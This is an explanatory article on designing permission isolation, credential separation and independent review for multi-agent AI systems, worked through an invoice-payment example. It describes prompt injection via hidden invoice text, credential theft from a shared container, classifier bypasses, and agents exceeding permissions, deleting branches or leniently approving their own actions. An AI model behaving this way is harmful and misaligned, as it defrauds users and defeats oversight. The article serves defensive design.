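# Permission isolation and independent review in multi-agent AI systems

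## What separation between AI agents means

Permission isolation and independent review are two ways of controlling AI systems in which several agents divide the work. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls software tools and acts on what they return. Permission isolation gives each agent its own limited set of tools, data and credentials, and software outside the model enforces the limits. A credential is a secret or token that a service accepts as proof that the caller is allowed to act. Independent review is a check by a participant whose information, permissions and errors do not depend on those of the participant being reviewed.

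Developers often call one agent the author and another the reviewer. Both may be the same model, reading the same text and using the same password, or they may be two programs on different machines with different keys. Whether the review can stop a harmful action depends on which of these the developer built.

### How an agent acts

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that it cannot edit a file or remember yesterday's session. It also cannot move money. Those abilities come from the harness, the ordinary software around the model, which assembles its input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

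*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first puts together the context, which is all the text the model receives for its next output. In Codex, the context includes general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. The harness sends the context to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the context and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a message with no tool call.

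The user's instructions and the contents of a web page the agent has just fetched end up in the same running text. Codex attaches a role to each item to indicate how much weight the model should give it. Roles don't isolate the items from each other, so text from a stranger can still influence what the model does next.

Software can also stop an action at the harness, because a tool call has no effect until the harness carries it out. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a permission model that sorts actions into those the harness allows automatically, those that need approval, and those it prohibits. The paper also separates permissions from the sandbox, an execution environment where the operating system or infrastructure enforces limits on files, network and processes. The sandbox limits what the agent's code can reach at all, permissions determine which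 of the reachable actions the agent may take without asking, and either can fail while the other works.

A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex provides, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Codex also places a description of the sandbox in the model's context. The sandbox would still work without that description, but if someone removed the sandbox and kept the description, the only remaining protection would be the model's tendency to comply with it. Much of what follows depends on this difference between a limit in the prompt and a limit in the surrounding software.

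### How one agent starts another

An orchestrating agent splits a task into parts and hands some of them to sub-agents. It usually starts a sub-agent with a tool call. The orchestrator's model writes an instruction, and the harness puts it in a new context and runs a second loop. When that loop ends, the harness returns the result to the orchestrator.

In the new context, the orchestrator's instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so any task in it looks fully authorised, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains about the company's coding agent. If an orchestrator starts a reviewer with the words "confirm this payment, the finance director has agreed", the reviewer cannot tell from its context alone whether the finance director agreed.

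A new context does not give an agent new permissions, either. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports that eligible sub-agents in Codex inherit the main agent's permissions.

### Two older rules

Computer security had rules for dividing power among people and programs long before language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit when a privilege has been misused. The paper uses the term "principal" for the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and which is therefore the unit of accountability. A principal can be a person or an AI agent.

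The other rule is separation of duties, which David Clark and David Wilson brought from commercial practice into computer security in 1987. No single party should be able to both propose and complete a sensitive action. An accounts clerk who can add companies to the supplier register and pay invoices can invent a company, register it and pay it. If one employee maintains the register and a different one releases payments, the same fraud needs two people.

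Least privilege alone would not have prevented this fraud. A clerk whose job includes both keeping the register and making payments needs access to both, so even the minimum privileges for the job are enough to commit the fraud. Separation of duties divides the job between two people. The company can then apply least privilege by removing the register keeper's access to the bank and the payer's ability to edit the register.

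The accounting rule depends on two employees being separate people, each with their own password, judgment and reason to refuse. Two AI agents may not have any of these separately.

### The payment example

Suppose a company receives an invoice for 48,000 euros from a supplier. A preparer agent reads the invoice, looks up the supplier and drafts a payment with a payee, an account number, an amount and an invoice reference. A reviewer agent compares the draft with the purchase order and the delivery record, then approves or rejects it. A payment service, ordinary software connected to the bank, executes the payment if it is approved. No employee looks at the payment before the money leaves.

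The two agents may share up to five things.

- Context. If the agents share one, the reviewer reads everything the preparer read and wrote, including the preparer's reasons for thinking the payment correct and anything odd in the invoice.
- Tools. If both agents have the same set, the preparer can call the approval function and the reviewer can rewrite the draft it is supposed to judge.
- Credentials. If both agents use one token, the payment service cannot tell which of them sent a request. In Saltzer and Schroeder's sense it is dealing with a single principal, whatever names the agents have.
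- Execution environment. If both agents run code on the same machine with the same files, the preparer's code can alter the purchase order before the reviewer opens it.
- Model weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model responds. Two agents with the same weights may overlook the same errors, a problem that a later section takes up.

These can vary separately. The table gives four arrangements that a developer could plausibly describe as "one agent prepares, another reviews".

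| Arrangement | Context | Tools | Credentials | Execution environment | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation in which the model plays both roles | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Reviewer started as a sub-agent with inherited permissions | Separate | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Reviewer from another company's model, running under the preparer's account | Separate | Shared | Shared | Shared | Separate |
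| Reviewer with its own machine, read-only tools and approval token, on the same model | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Shared |

In the third arrangement, the preparer can still send the payment without waiting for the reviewer's answer, although this arrangement might look the most independent to a buyer because it uses models from two companies. In the fourth, the preparer cannot directly approve its own draft, but the reviewer may well make the same mistakes as the preparer. Neither arrangement is clearly better in general, because they protect against different things.

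A weakness in one layer can also cancel a separation in another. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design of a hosted agent service in which code written by Claude, the company's model, ran in the same container (a closed-off environment for running software) as the credentials. An attacker could use a malicious instruction to get Claude to read the credentials from its own environment, then use them to start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic responded by making the credentials unreachable from wherever the generated code runs. In the payment example, giving the two agents different credentials would achieve nothing if both sets were stored in a folder that either agent could open.

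Total separation between agents is neither possible nor desirable. Under what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete isolation, no information or control flows between principals, so a reviewer could never receive the draft. Some channel has to stay open between the agents, and designers must choose what passes through it. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that every mechanism two users share is a potential path for information between them, which is a good reason to check whether the agents need to share each of the five layers.

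### Why a preparer might act wrongly

A reviewer has to deal with dangers that have different causes. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and each has a version in the payment example.

The preparer may make an honest mistake. Anthropic describes an agent that misjudges how far an action's effects reach, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. A preparer might mistake the live payment service for a test system, or choose the wrong supplier when two have similar names.

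An agent may understand the goal and try to help, but go beyond what the user would approve. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. Its internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A preparer that finds the supplier's account number out of date might come across an administrator's login in a settings file and use it to edit the supplier register. Such behaviour is hard to spot because there is no hostile reasoning behind it and each step looks like sensible problem-solving.

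A third possibility is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them. They might add white text to the invoice's white background, telling any AI system that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number.

Finally, the preparer may pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice at the time, though it evaluates every model it releases for this behavior. That is a company's statement about its own models at one date, and it would be unwise to design a payment system that relies on it staying true.

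The kind of separation that helps depends on the cause of the problem. A reviewer that independently checks the purchase order has a fair chance of catching an honest mistake. Narrow tools and credentials help more against overreach, because they limit what the agent can do. If an invoice contains an injected instruction, a reviewer that shares the preparer's context will also read it and may follow it. A preparer with its own goal is the worst case, because it can look for the weakest layer. As Anthropic notes, blocking the action works in all four cases, and nobody has to identify the cause first.

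### Guarantee and probability

"A second agent reviews every payment" can mean that the system's structure guarantees no payment happens without the reviewer. It can also make the separate claim that the reviewer usually notices when something is wrong, which is a probability about a model's behaviour.

A policy gate can supply the guarantee. It is ordinary code outside the model that allows, refuses or escalates a proposed action by fixed rules. If the payment service rejects any order that lacks an approval made with the reviewer's own credential, a mistaken or hijacked preparer cannot send the 48,000 euros alone, however persuasive its output. This holds only if the preparer has no other route to the bank and no access to the reviewer's credential, the approval covers only this payment, and the gate's code is correct. An engineer can check all of these conditions without predicting what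 any model will do.

How often a reviewer approves a bad payment has to be measured, because no such inspection reveals it. Claude Code's auto mode replaces the user's approval clicks with a model-based reviewer. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on 52 real cases of overreach, it let through 17%, or about nine. The share of harmful actions that a reviewer lets through is its miss rate.

A little arithmetic shows how the two claims combine. Let *w* be the number of wrong drafts in a year, *b* the chance that a wrong draft reaches the bank without the reviewer's decision, and *m* the miss rate. The number of wrong payments is then

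*w* × (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*).

If there are 50 wrong drafts, none can bypass the reviewer, and the reviewer misses 17% of them, between eight and nine wrong payments go out. The 17% rate comes from coding, so it is only an illustration here. If one wrong draft in five bypasses the reviewer, the number rises to about 17. A structural guarantee sets the bypass rate, *b*, to zero but doesn't change the reviewer's miss rate, *m*, which only a better reviewer lowers. If an attacker controls the preparer and knows of an open route around the reviewer, *b* is close to one, and even a perfect reviewer makes almost no difference.

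The opposite failure occurs when a reviewer must take part but pays poor attention. Chen and colleagues measure how many principals an action requires, and state that they count each reviewer regardless of its independence or diligence. Human reviewers have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so this is not an error rate. But Anthropic also describes users who see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. In the formula, *b* stays at zero for those users while *m* rises.

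## Roles assigned by prompt inside one shared model

The easiest way to add a reviewer is to describe one in a prompt. A developer writes "You are a careful payments controller. Check this draft", and the same model that drafted the payment then reviews it. MetaGPT and ChatDev, two frameworks from 2023, popularised this pattern by assigning language models roles in a software company, such as product manager, programmer and tester. The pattern is still common. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) observes that in most multi-agent systems, all the agents run on the same base model and differ only in their prompts, tools and positions in the workflow.

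A model *f* samples its next message from the probability distribution *f*(· | *p*, *h*), where *p* is the role prompt and *h* is the history (the request, the documents, the earlier messages and the tool results). If author and reviewer share *f* and *h*, only *p* differs between them. A different *p* can direct the model to other parts of the text, give it stricter criteria and make its tone sterner, but it cannot add a fact that is missing from *h*. Permissions and credentials are not part of the expression because they are set in the harness and the payment service.

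### One conversation that switches roles

In the simplest version, the harness keeps a single chat history. After the model drafts the payment under the preparer's role prompt, the harness appends the reviewer's role prompt as a user message and sends the whole history back to the model, which replies with the review.

Suppose the invoice for 48,000 euros contains hidden text giving a new bank account. During preparation, the model accepts the change and writes that the supplier has moved banks. When the review begins, the history contains the hidden text, the model's acceptance of it and a draft based on both. The reviewer prompt may well lead the model to recheck the amount or notice a missing reference. But if the model didn't check the supplier register during preparation, the old account number isn't in the history, and a review that only rereads the history can't compare the two numbers.

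A bad review also stays in the conversation. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a multi-agent search for mathematical proofs in which the system's own verifier contaminated the memory that guided later attempts. Security researchers know this hazard from attackers who plant false material in an agent's memory, but no attacker was involved here. In the payment conversation, one mistaken objection ("this supplier is not on the register") could likewise influence every later draft.

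### Several calls that read one transcript

The harness can instead make a separate call for each role. It builds a new context, puts the reviewer's role prompt at the top and copies in the transcript of the preparer's work. Splitting the calls changes very little, because each call still draws from *f*(· | *p*, *h*) with the same *f* and the same *h*, even though a diagram of the system would show two agents.

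*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* turns this into a proposition. One conversation that switches roles produces transcripts with exactly the same probabilities as separate agents do, under three conditions:

- A tool's effects depend only on its inputs.
- The choice of the next role depends only on the visible history and the tool outputs.
- The model picks its words deterministically, or with the same random numbers in both set-ups.

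The proof is by induction on the steps. Both set-ups start in the same state and query the same distribution, so they reach any given next state with the same probability, and the same argument applies to every later step.

The proposition assumes that the separate agents see the same history. If the harness gave the reviewer the register entry but withheld the preparer's explanation, the equivalence would not hold. The proposition is therefore an argument against multi-agent review only when the reviewer gets what the preparer got and nothing else.

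The paper's experiments broadly agree with the proof. Two automatic design methods, AFlow and the paper's own OneFlow, produced workflows for coding, mathematics and question answering. GPT-4o mini, a small model, ran each workflow both as separate agents and as one conversation. OneFlow's workflow solved 91.6% of the HumanEval programming problems with separate agents and 92.1% in one conversation. On the MATH benchmark, the figures were 53.4% and 54.1%. But AFlow's score on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, fell from 72.1 with separate agents to 68.4 in one conversation.

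These workflows, run with separate agents, did better than asking the model once, directly, on all six public benchmarks. Dividing the task into steps therefore seems to help, but giving each step its own agent adds little if the agents are copies that share a history. This is only indirect evidence about oversight, because the benchmarks measure accuracy and involve no attempts to get a bad action approved.

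In the payment example, the reviewer call might find "supplier verified" in the transcript. An attentive reviewer could notice that the transcript contains no register lookup, but the call may miss this. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in a fixed sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had supplied any substantial evidence. This is a single case, but the same failure can occur in any pipeline where the last role works from summaries written by earlier roles.

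### Role prompts with common tools and one account

Failures have more serious consequences when the agents can act. Suppose the preparer and the reviewer share a token for the payment service and the same tools, which can look up a supplier, edit the register, draft a payment and release it. The preparer's prompt ends with "Never release a payment yourself". The reviewer's prompt ends with "Release the payment only if the invoice, the order and the delivery record agree".

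Normally, the preparer drafts a payment, the harness calls the reviewer, and the reviewer releases it. But only a sentence in a prompt keeps the preparer from requesting the release itself. If it does so, perhaps because the invoice contained an instruction to pay at once, the harness finds the release function on the list of permitted tools and runs it. The payment service receives a valid token and pays.

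Jing (2026), in the single-author preprint *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested how reliably Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra follow such a sentence. All three received the same system prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action, and had to decide 150 cases five times each. Most cases involved commands on a Windows computer. Thirty of the 150 were harmless, 30 were openly dangerous, such as deleting protected files, and 59 disguised a dangerous command to get it past simple rules. The rest involved tampered approvals and broken configurations.

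Of 2,250 attempted calls, 2,249 completed and 2,164 gave a parseable decision. The models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations (349 of 447 parseable decisions) and 94.7% of the disguised ones. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, and according to Jing it treated the bare request "please execute this" as authorisation. The other two models often asked for confirmation of harmless work, Claude Opus 5 in 28.0% of such calls and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 62.7%.

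In these headline figures, Jing counts "ask for confirmation" as permission, on the assumption that the agent will grant its own request. Across all cases, GPT-6 Astra answered "execute" 67.3% of the time and "ask" 32.7%. If a person answered the questions, and silence meant no, some of the dangerous operations would have stopped there, so 78.1% is too high for a system with a real approver. This objection is weaker for the payment system described here, where the question would go to another role played by the same model. The models also only gave verdicts and didn't run anything. Jing designed both the test and the alternative it supports, a gate and an executor outside the model (covered later, with credentials).

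Jing set the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's choice of words, to zero, but repeated runs of the same case still agreed only 48.7 to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. This inconsistency matters a great deal in a reviewer if the preparer can resubmit. If a reviewer passes a particular bad draft in one run out of five and the preparer submits it three times, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, assuming the runs are independent.

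A second source, *Mind the GAP* (2026), suggests that prompts do influence how agents use tools, but not enough to rely on. It measured how often six models avoided every forbidden tool call. Under a neutral prompt, the rate ranged from 21 to 80%, mostly because some models used tools less. Among interactions with at least one tool call, only 11 to 24% were free of forbidden ones. This matters for a payment agent, which can't do its job without using tools. Prompts with stronger safety wording reduced leaks in all six models, and prompts that encouraged tool use made five of the six less safe.

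### Whether a second pass finds the errors

Even if the preparer obeys and the review takes place, it can help only if the model notices what it got wrong the first time. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its own answer without new evidence. Huang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning, and Kamoi and colleagues argued in 2024 that the literature often overstated the method's success.

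Newer results are mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks. A second pass lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (inferring causes from correlations). Some gains were large. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, even though the second pass made 44 of its 230 initially correct answers wrong.

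Whether a second pass pays depends heavily on how good the first one was. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are correct, *r* the share of wrong answers that the second pass repairs, and *q* the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *q*.

When Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers on BoolQ, it corrected 35.0% of the wrong ones and made 5.4% of the correct ones wrong. At those rates, revision lowers accuracy if more than about 87% of first answers are correct. The model started at 89%, so its accuracy fell slightly. The loss would be larger for a payment preparer that is right 98% of the time. Of 1,000 drafts, the second pass would correct 7 of the 20 wrong ones and introduce errors into 53 correct ones.

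That may still be an acceptable trade. On a yes/no question, changing the answer amounts to rejecting it, so the same rates describe a reviewer with a 65% miss rate and a 5.4% false denial rate (the share of harmless actions it blocks). A company might gladly delay 53 good invoices to stop 7 bad payments. But the reviewer should then be able only to reject drafts, because if it can rewrite them, some of the 53 invoices could be paid to the wrong account instead of paid late.

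A second pass can also leave accuracy unchanged. OLMo-3-7B got 533 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems right before the second pass and the same number after it. The model kept its own answer in 869 cases and the software kept it by default in another 432, but a log of this process would list all 1,301 as completed reviews.

A harsher prompt, such as one telling the model to be a ruthless auditor, may make such a reviewer raise more objections without making them better. Zhang compared five wordings of the revision instruction on 11 models, using BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. The wordings that pressed hardest for a new answer increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

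Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They tested mostly larger, commercially served models, and a second pass improved the pooled results on every benchmark. The clearest gains came on SAT, a logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The second pass removed about 66% of the SAT errors on average and changed at most 2.1% of any model's answers from right to wrong. On the other question sets, that share reached 13.25%. On one multiple-choice set, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Across the subtasks of one reasoning benchmark, revision tended to help more where answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65, with other language models judging verifiability).

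I would expect payments to contain both kinds of task.

The model can check from the text whether the invoice lines add up to 48,000 euros and whether that total matches the purchase order, but it cannot establish whether a notice about a new bank account is genuine by rereading it.

### Leniency towards the model's own earlier turn

The position of the draft in the context also affects the review. A chat model's input labels each message as the user's or the model's own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge the same action in different positions. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user message in a fresh context. In the other conditions, the model judged the action in the same turn that produced it or in the next turn.

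The models were more lenient towards actions in their own turns, especially bad ones. In a test with software patches, the researchers ran the code to determine which patches worked. They then measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one. This rate was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch appeared in the previous turn and 0.89 when the model rated it in the same turn. In one setting, the bias made models five times more likely to approve patches that followed a prompt injection. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. More reasoning before the rating did not reliably help.

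Telling the model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. In a fresh context, average ratings under "you wrote this" and "another model wrote this" were within about half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The researchers did not test whether such a sentence would cancel the bias when the patch appears in the model's own turn, so a developer shouldn't count on "you are an independent reviewer" to do so.

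The equivalence proof assumes identical input, so it leaves out this practical difference between one conversation and several calls. The harness largely avoids the bias if it pastes the preparer's transcript into a user message, but the bias can return if it replays the transcript with the original labels. A later section covers what a fresh context achieves for copies of one model.

The bias is also easy to miss in testing. It was much weaker when the models judged patches from other models, and in the patch test it disappeared, with the score staying at 0.99 even when the patch appeared in the model's own turn. A company that tests its payment reviewer on a stored set of bad drafts could therefore overestimate how well the reviewer will work once deployed. However, Khullar and colleagues used fairly simple tasks and did not study long, multi-step sessions, so the size of the effect in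 a real payment system is unknown.

### Failed checks in multi-agent systems

Checking failures are common enough to have their own category in MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. MAST distinguishes agents that skip the check or cut it short from agents that complete it but reach the wrong verdict.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to runs of newer models. Wrong verdicts distinguished failed runs from successful ones more sharply than any other type of failure. With Gemini-3-Flash, they occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, they occurred in 94% and 50%. Some of this association is expected, because a run that ends in a wrong answer has usually passed a check it should have failed. But the results show that having a verification step is not evidence that a workflow catches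 errors.

Adding reviewer roles can create the opposite problem, rejecting good work. *Viva La Vida* attributes its verifier's failures to counting errors in the checking process as rejections while also requiring unanimity for acceptance. Suppose three reviewer roles each block 5% of good invoices and all three must approve. If they block the same invoices, the company still blocks 5%, but if they block entirely different ones, it blocks 15%. With a shared model the overlap is probably large, in which case the extra roles add few wrongful rejections but also catch few additional errors.

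### Where shared roles are worth using

The most obvious advantage is lower cost. A model can store its intermediate calculations for text it has already processed and, if the roles share one conversation, reuse them at every change of role. Assuming ideal reuse, *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* estimates that OneFlow's workflow for GSM8K cost $0.39 in one conversation and $0.62 with separate agents, at almost the same accuracy. When the researchers measured running times on Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, the two set-ups took about equally long.

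A reviewer that sees the whole history may know that the buyer agreed to a partial delivery, which explains why the invoice and the order differ. A reviewer that saw only the final form might reject a valid payment. However, seeing the whole history also exposes the reviewer to the preparer's excuses and to any hidden instructions.

Shared roles are much more useful when the second pass has information the first one lacked. For example, the harness could run ordinary code that compares the draft's account number with the register, then append the result to the conversation. If the result is "no match", *h* contains a new fact, and the model no longer has to find the problem by rereading its own work. A checklist can have a similar effect if it requires the model to fetch evidence, for example by looking up and quoting the registered account number, instead of only telling it to "check carefully".

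Review by a prompted role in the same model may be enough for a report or piece of code that a person or test suite will check before anyone uses it. In the payment system, this review can catch a wrong total or a missing order number, but it cannot control the release function.

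## Separate inputs: what the reviewer sees

A reviewer's input can differ from the author's even when both run on the same model, because the harness controls what goes into each context. The harness might give the payment reviewer everything the preparer read and wrote, only the preparer's summary, only the finished draft, or the draft plus records that the reviewer fetches itself. These choices lead to very different reviews, and giving the reviewer more text does not always improve the review.

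### Accounts and evidence

A preparer's summary is a set of claims. Suppose one says, "Invoice 2207, 48,000 euros, matches the order. The supplier has changed banks and the new details are confirmed." If the new account number came from hidden text in the invoice, the summary is false, even if the preparer did not mean to deceive anyone. A reviewer that reads only this summary has the conclusion it is supposed to test but no evidence to test it against.

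Some of the bank changes that suppliers announce are genuine and some are fraudulent, and the summary may read the same either way. A reviewer with the same input in both cases will approve both at the same rate. If *m* is its miss rate on such drafts and *d* its false denial rate, then

*m* + *d* = 1.

A stricter prompt or a stronger model can make the reviewer approve fewer frauds or block fewer genuine payments, but not both. Suppose 40 drafts a year contain a new account number and two of them are fraudulent. A reviewer that approves three quarters of the drafts will, on average, approve 1.5 of the two frauds and block 9.5 of the 38 genuine payments. To reduce both errors, it needs an input that differs between fraudulent and genuine drafts, such as the account number in the supplier register.

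The equation also applies to a reviewer that sees too little. A bare order to pay 48,000 euros looks the same whether or not the company owes the money. Adding the preparer's explanation doesn't necessarily help, because a mistaken preparer can explain a wrong payment as fluently as a right one.

### What auto mode's classifier reads

The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode is a classifier, a separate call to a Claude model that judges shell commands, web requests and other risky actions before the harness runs them. Anthropic tried several inputs for it. In the March 2026 design that Anthropic describes, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's prose, the descriptions attached to its tool calls, and everything the tools returned.

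Removing the prose stops the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. Removing the tool outputs protects against prompt injection, since hostile text usually arrives through them. If a file tells the agent to send the project's secret settings to an outside web address, the classifier doesn't need to read the file to judge the action, because sending secrets to a stranger conflicts with the user's request whatever prompted it.

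The tool calls contain a lot of evidence. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges what the script does, not only the short command that starts it. Some of the agent's framing presumably still reaches the classifier, since a script can contain comments.

Anthropic tested two other inputs. Putting the agent's messages and the tool results back made the classifier perform worse on the company's test set of real overreach. Anthropic tentatively suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the decision. The classifier had the lowest miss rate when it saw only tool calls, but without the user's messages it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

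This evidence is useful but limited. The test set has only 52 cases, Anthropic published no figures for the comparison, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the agent's prose from that of the tool results. The user's messages can also mislead the classifier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but read a vague request, such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), as consent to more than it covered.

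The main drawback of this design is that the classifier cannot determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the agent may have looked up the ID or made it up, and the classifier receives the same input either way. Anthropic accepts this limitation to gain resistance to injection.

That trade-off looks much worse for payments. A dangerous coding action often looks dangerous by itself, but a fraudulent payment can differ from a correct one only in the account number. If the user wrote "pay today's invoices", a classifier that reads only this message and the payment call cannot determine whether the account number came from the supplier register or from hidden text.

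A classifier that never reads the agent's reasoning will also miss cases where the agent's steps look harmless but its reasoning reveals a harmful aim. Anthropic treats separate monitoring of that reasoning as a complement to the classifier. The classifier doesn't read tool outputs either, so Anthropic runs a probe on them before the agent reads them and adds a warning when something looks like an injection.

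Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier now also receives the current state of the code repository before a destructive command, and whether the destination of an upload is public, private or trusted. Anthropic added this kind of context after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the system in a test. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic added rules for handling data at the same time, so the extra context may not account for the whole drop. The additions are facts about the environment, and the equivalent for a payment reviewer would be the supplier's registered account number.

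### Handing work to a sub-agent and back

A classifier that treats the user's messages as the source of authority can mistake an orchestrator's instruction for the user's, because that instruction takes the place of the user's message in a sub-agent's context. If a user asks for "today's invoices" and the orchestrator tells a sub-agent to "pay invoice 2207 to the new account", a classifier that sees only the sub-agent's history will see what looks like the user's request for that exact payment.

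Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when an agent delegates a task. At that point the history still contains the user's real messages, and the instruction to the sub-agent is recognisable as the agent's own choice, so the classifier can compare the two and refuse the delegation. If it allows the delegation, the sub-agent's own actions go through the same pipeline of checks.

A sub-agent with a legitimate task may still read an injected instruction partway through. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its full history of actions before the result goes back to the orchestrator. If the classifier finds something suspicious, the harness puts a security warning in front of the result and passes it on.

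The return check is weaker than the check at delegation. The orchestrator still receives the suspect result, and only its model's caution keeps it from acting on that result. The check also comes after the sub-agent has acted, which may be acceptable if the sub-agent wrote a draft but is too late if it transferred 48,000 euros.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Auto mode keeps hostile text from the reviewer, but the agent doing the work still reads it. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed a stricter arrangement called the dual-LLM pattern, which keeps such text from the model that decides what to do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a privileged model reads only trusted instructions and chooses the tool calls. A quarantined model reads the emails, invoices and web pages but has no access to privileged tools.

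*SPA* (2026) gives its quarantined model only an objective and the inputs for one step, with no tools and no memory of the plan. The model must reply with a single data object in a fixed format.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this pattern. The privileged model writes a Python program for the whole task before any model opens the untrusted documents. For the request "pay invoice 2207", a simplified program might be:

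```
invoice = read_file("invoice-2207")
fields = ask_quarantined("Extract account and amount", invoice)
send_payment(fields.account, fields.amount)
```

A special interpreter runs the program. It stores the invoice text in a variable that the privileged model never reads, and records where the text came from. The quarantined model extracts the account number and the amount, and the interpreter marks both as derived from the invoice. Before the payment call, the interpreter applies a security policy, a set of fixed rules that allow or refuse the call based on where each value came from.

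Suppose hidden text in the invoice asks for a further payment of 10,000 euros. Only the quarantined model reads it. The program contains one payment line, and the hidden text cannot add another. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes.

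Hidden text can also make the quarantined model return the wrong account number. The program would then run as written and pay the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), a formal analysis of such agents, treats an injection under the two-model pattern as a corrupted answer of this kind. A CaMeL policy could refuse any account number that comes from an invoice. But the program above takes the number from the invoice, so the policy would also block every legitimate payment unless the program got the number from the supplier register instead.

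### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Several groups have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some tool outputs contain injected instructions. They all found that very few attacks succeed but that the agent completes far fewer tasks.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran each of the 16 banking tasks three times. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 37.5% of the tasks when no attack was present. With the checks off, it completed 66.7% using GPT-5.2 and 70.8% using MiMo-v2.5. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports a similar drop on 21 tasks involving Slack. Across four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 tasks with policies and 13 to 17 without.

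On the full benchmark, *SecureClaw* (2026) reported that none of 629 attacks succeeded and that 29 of 97 tasks were completed without an attack. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 30.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for an undefended agent. They gave the privileged model three attempts instead of the default ten, and put the original result at about 35%. All four groups were presenting rival systems, so the exact size of the loss deserves some caution, but every comparison showed a loss.

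Much of the protection comes from fixing the plan early. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in a program for the user's task, so the two-model design generally resists it without any policy. In the other 47, the program could already contain everything the attacker needed. Paying an invoice is one example, because the plan has to include a payment.

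A plan written in advance also works badly for some tasks. A programmer fixing a bug runs the code, looks at the error and changes the plan, and Hu and colleagues argue that an agent has to do the same. They used bug reports containing injected instructions to test a version in which the quarantined model could pass no information to the privileged model. It fixed none of the bugs, because the privileged model had no access to what the reports described.

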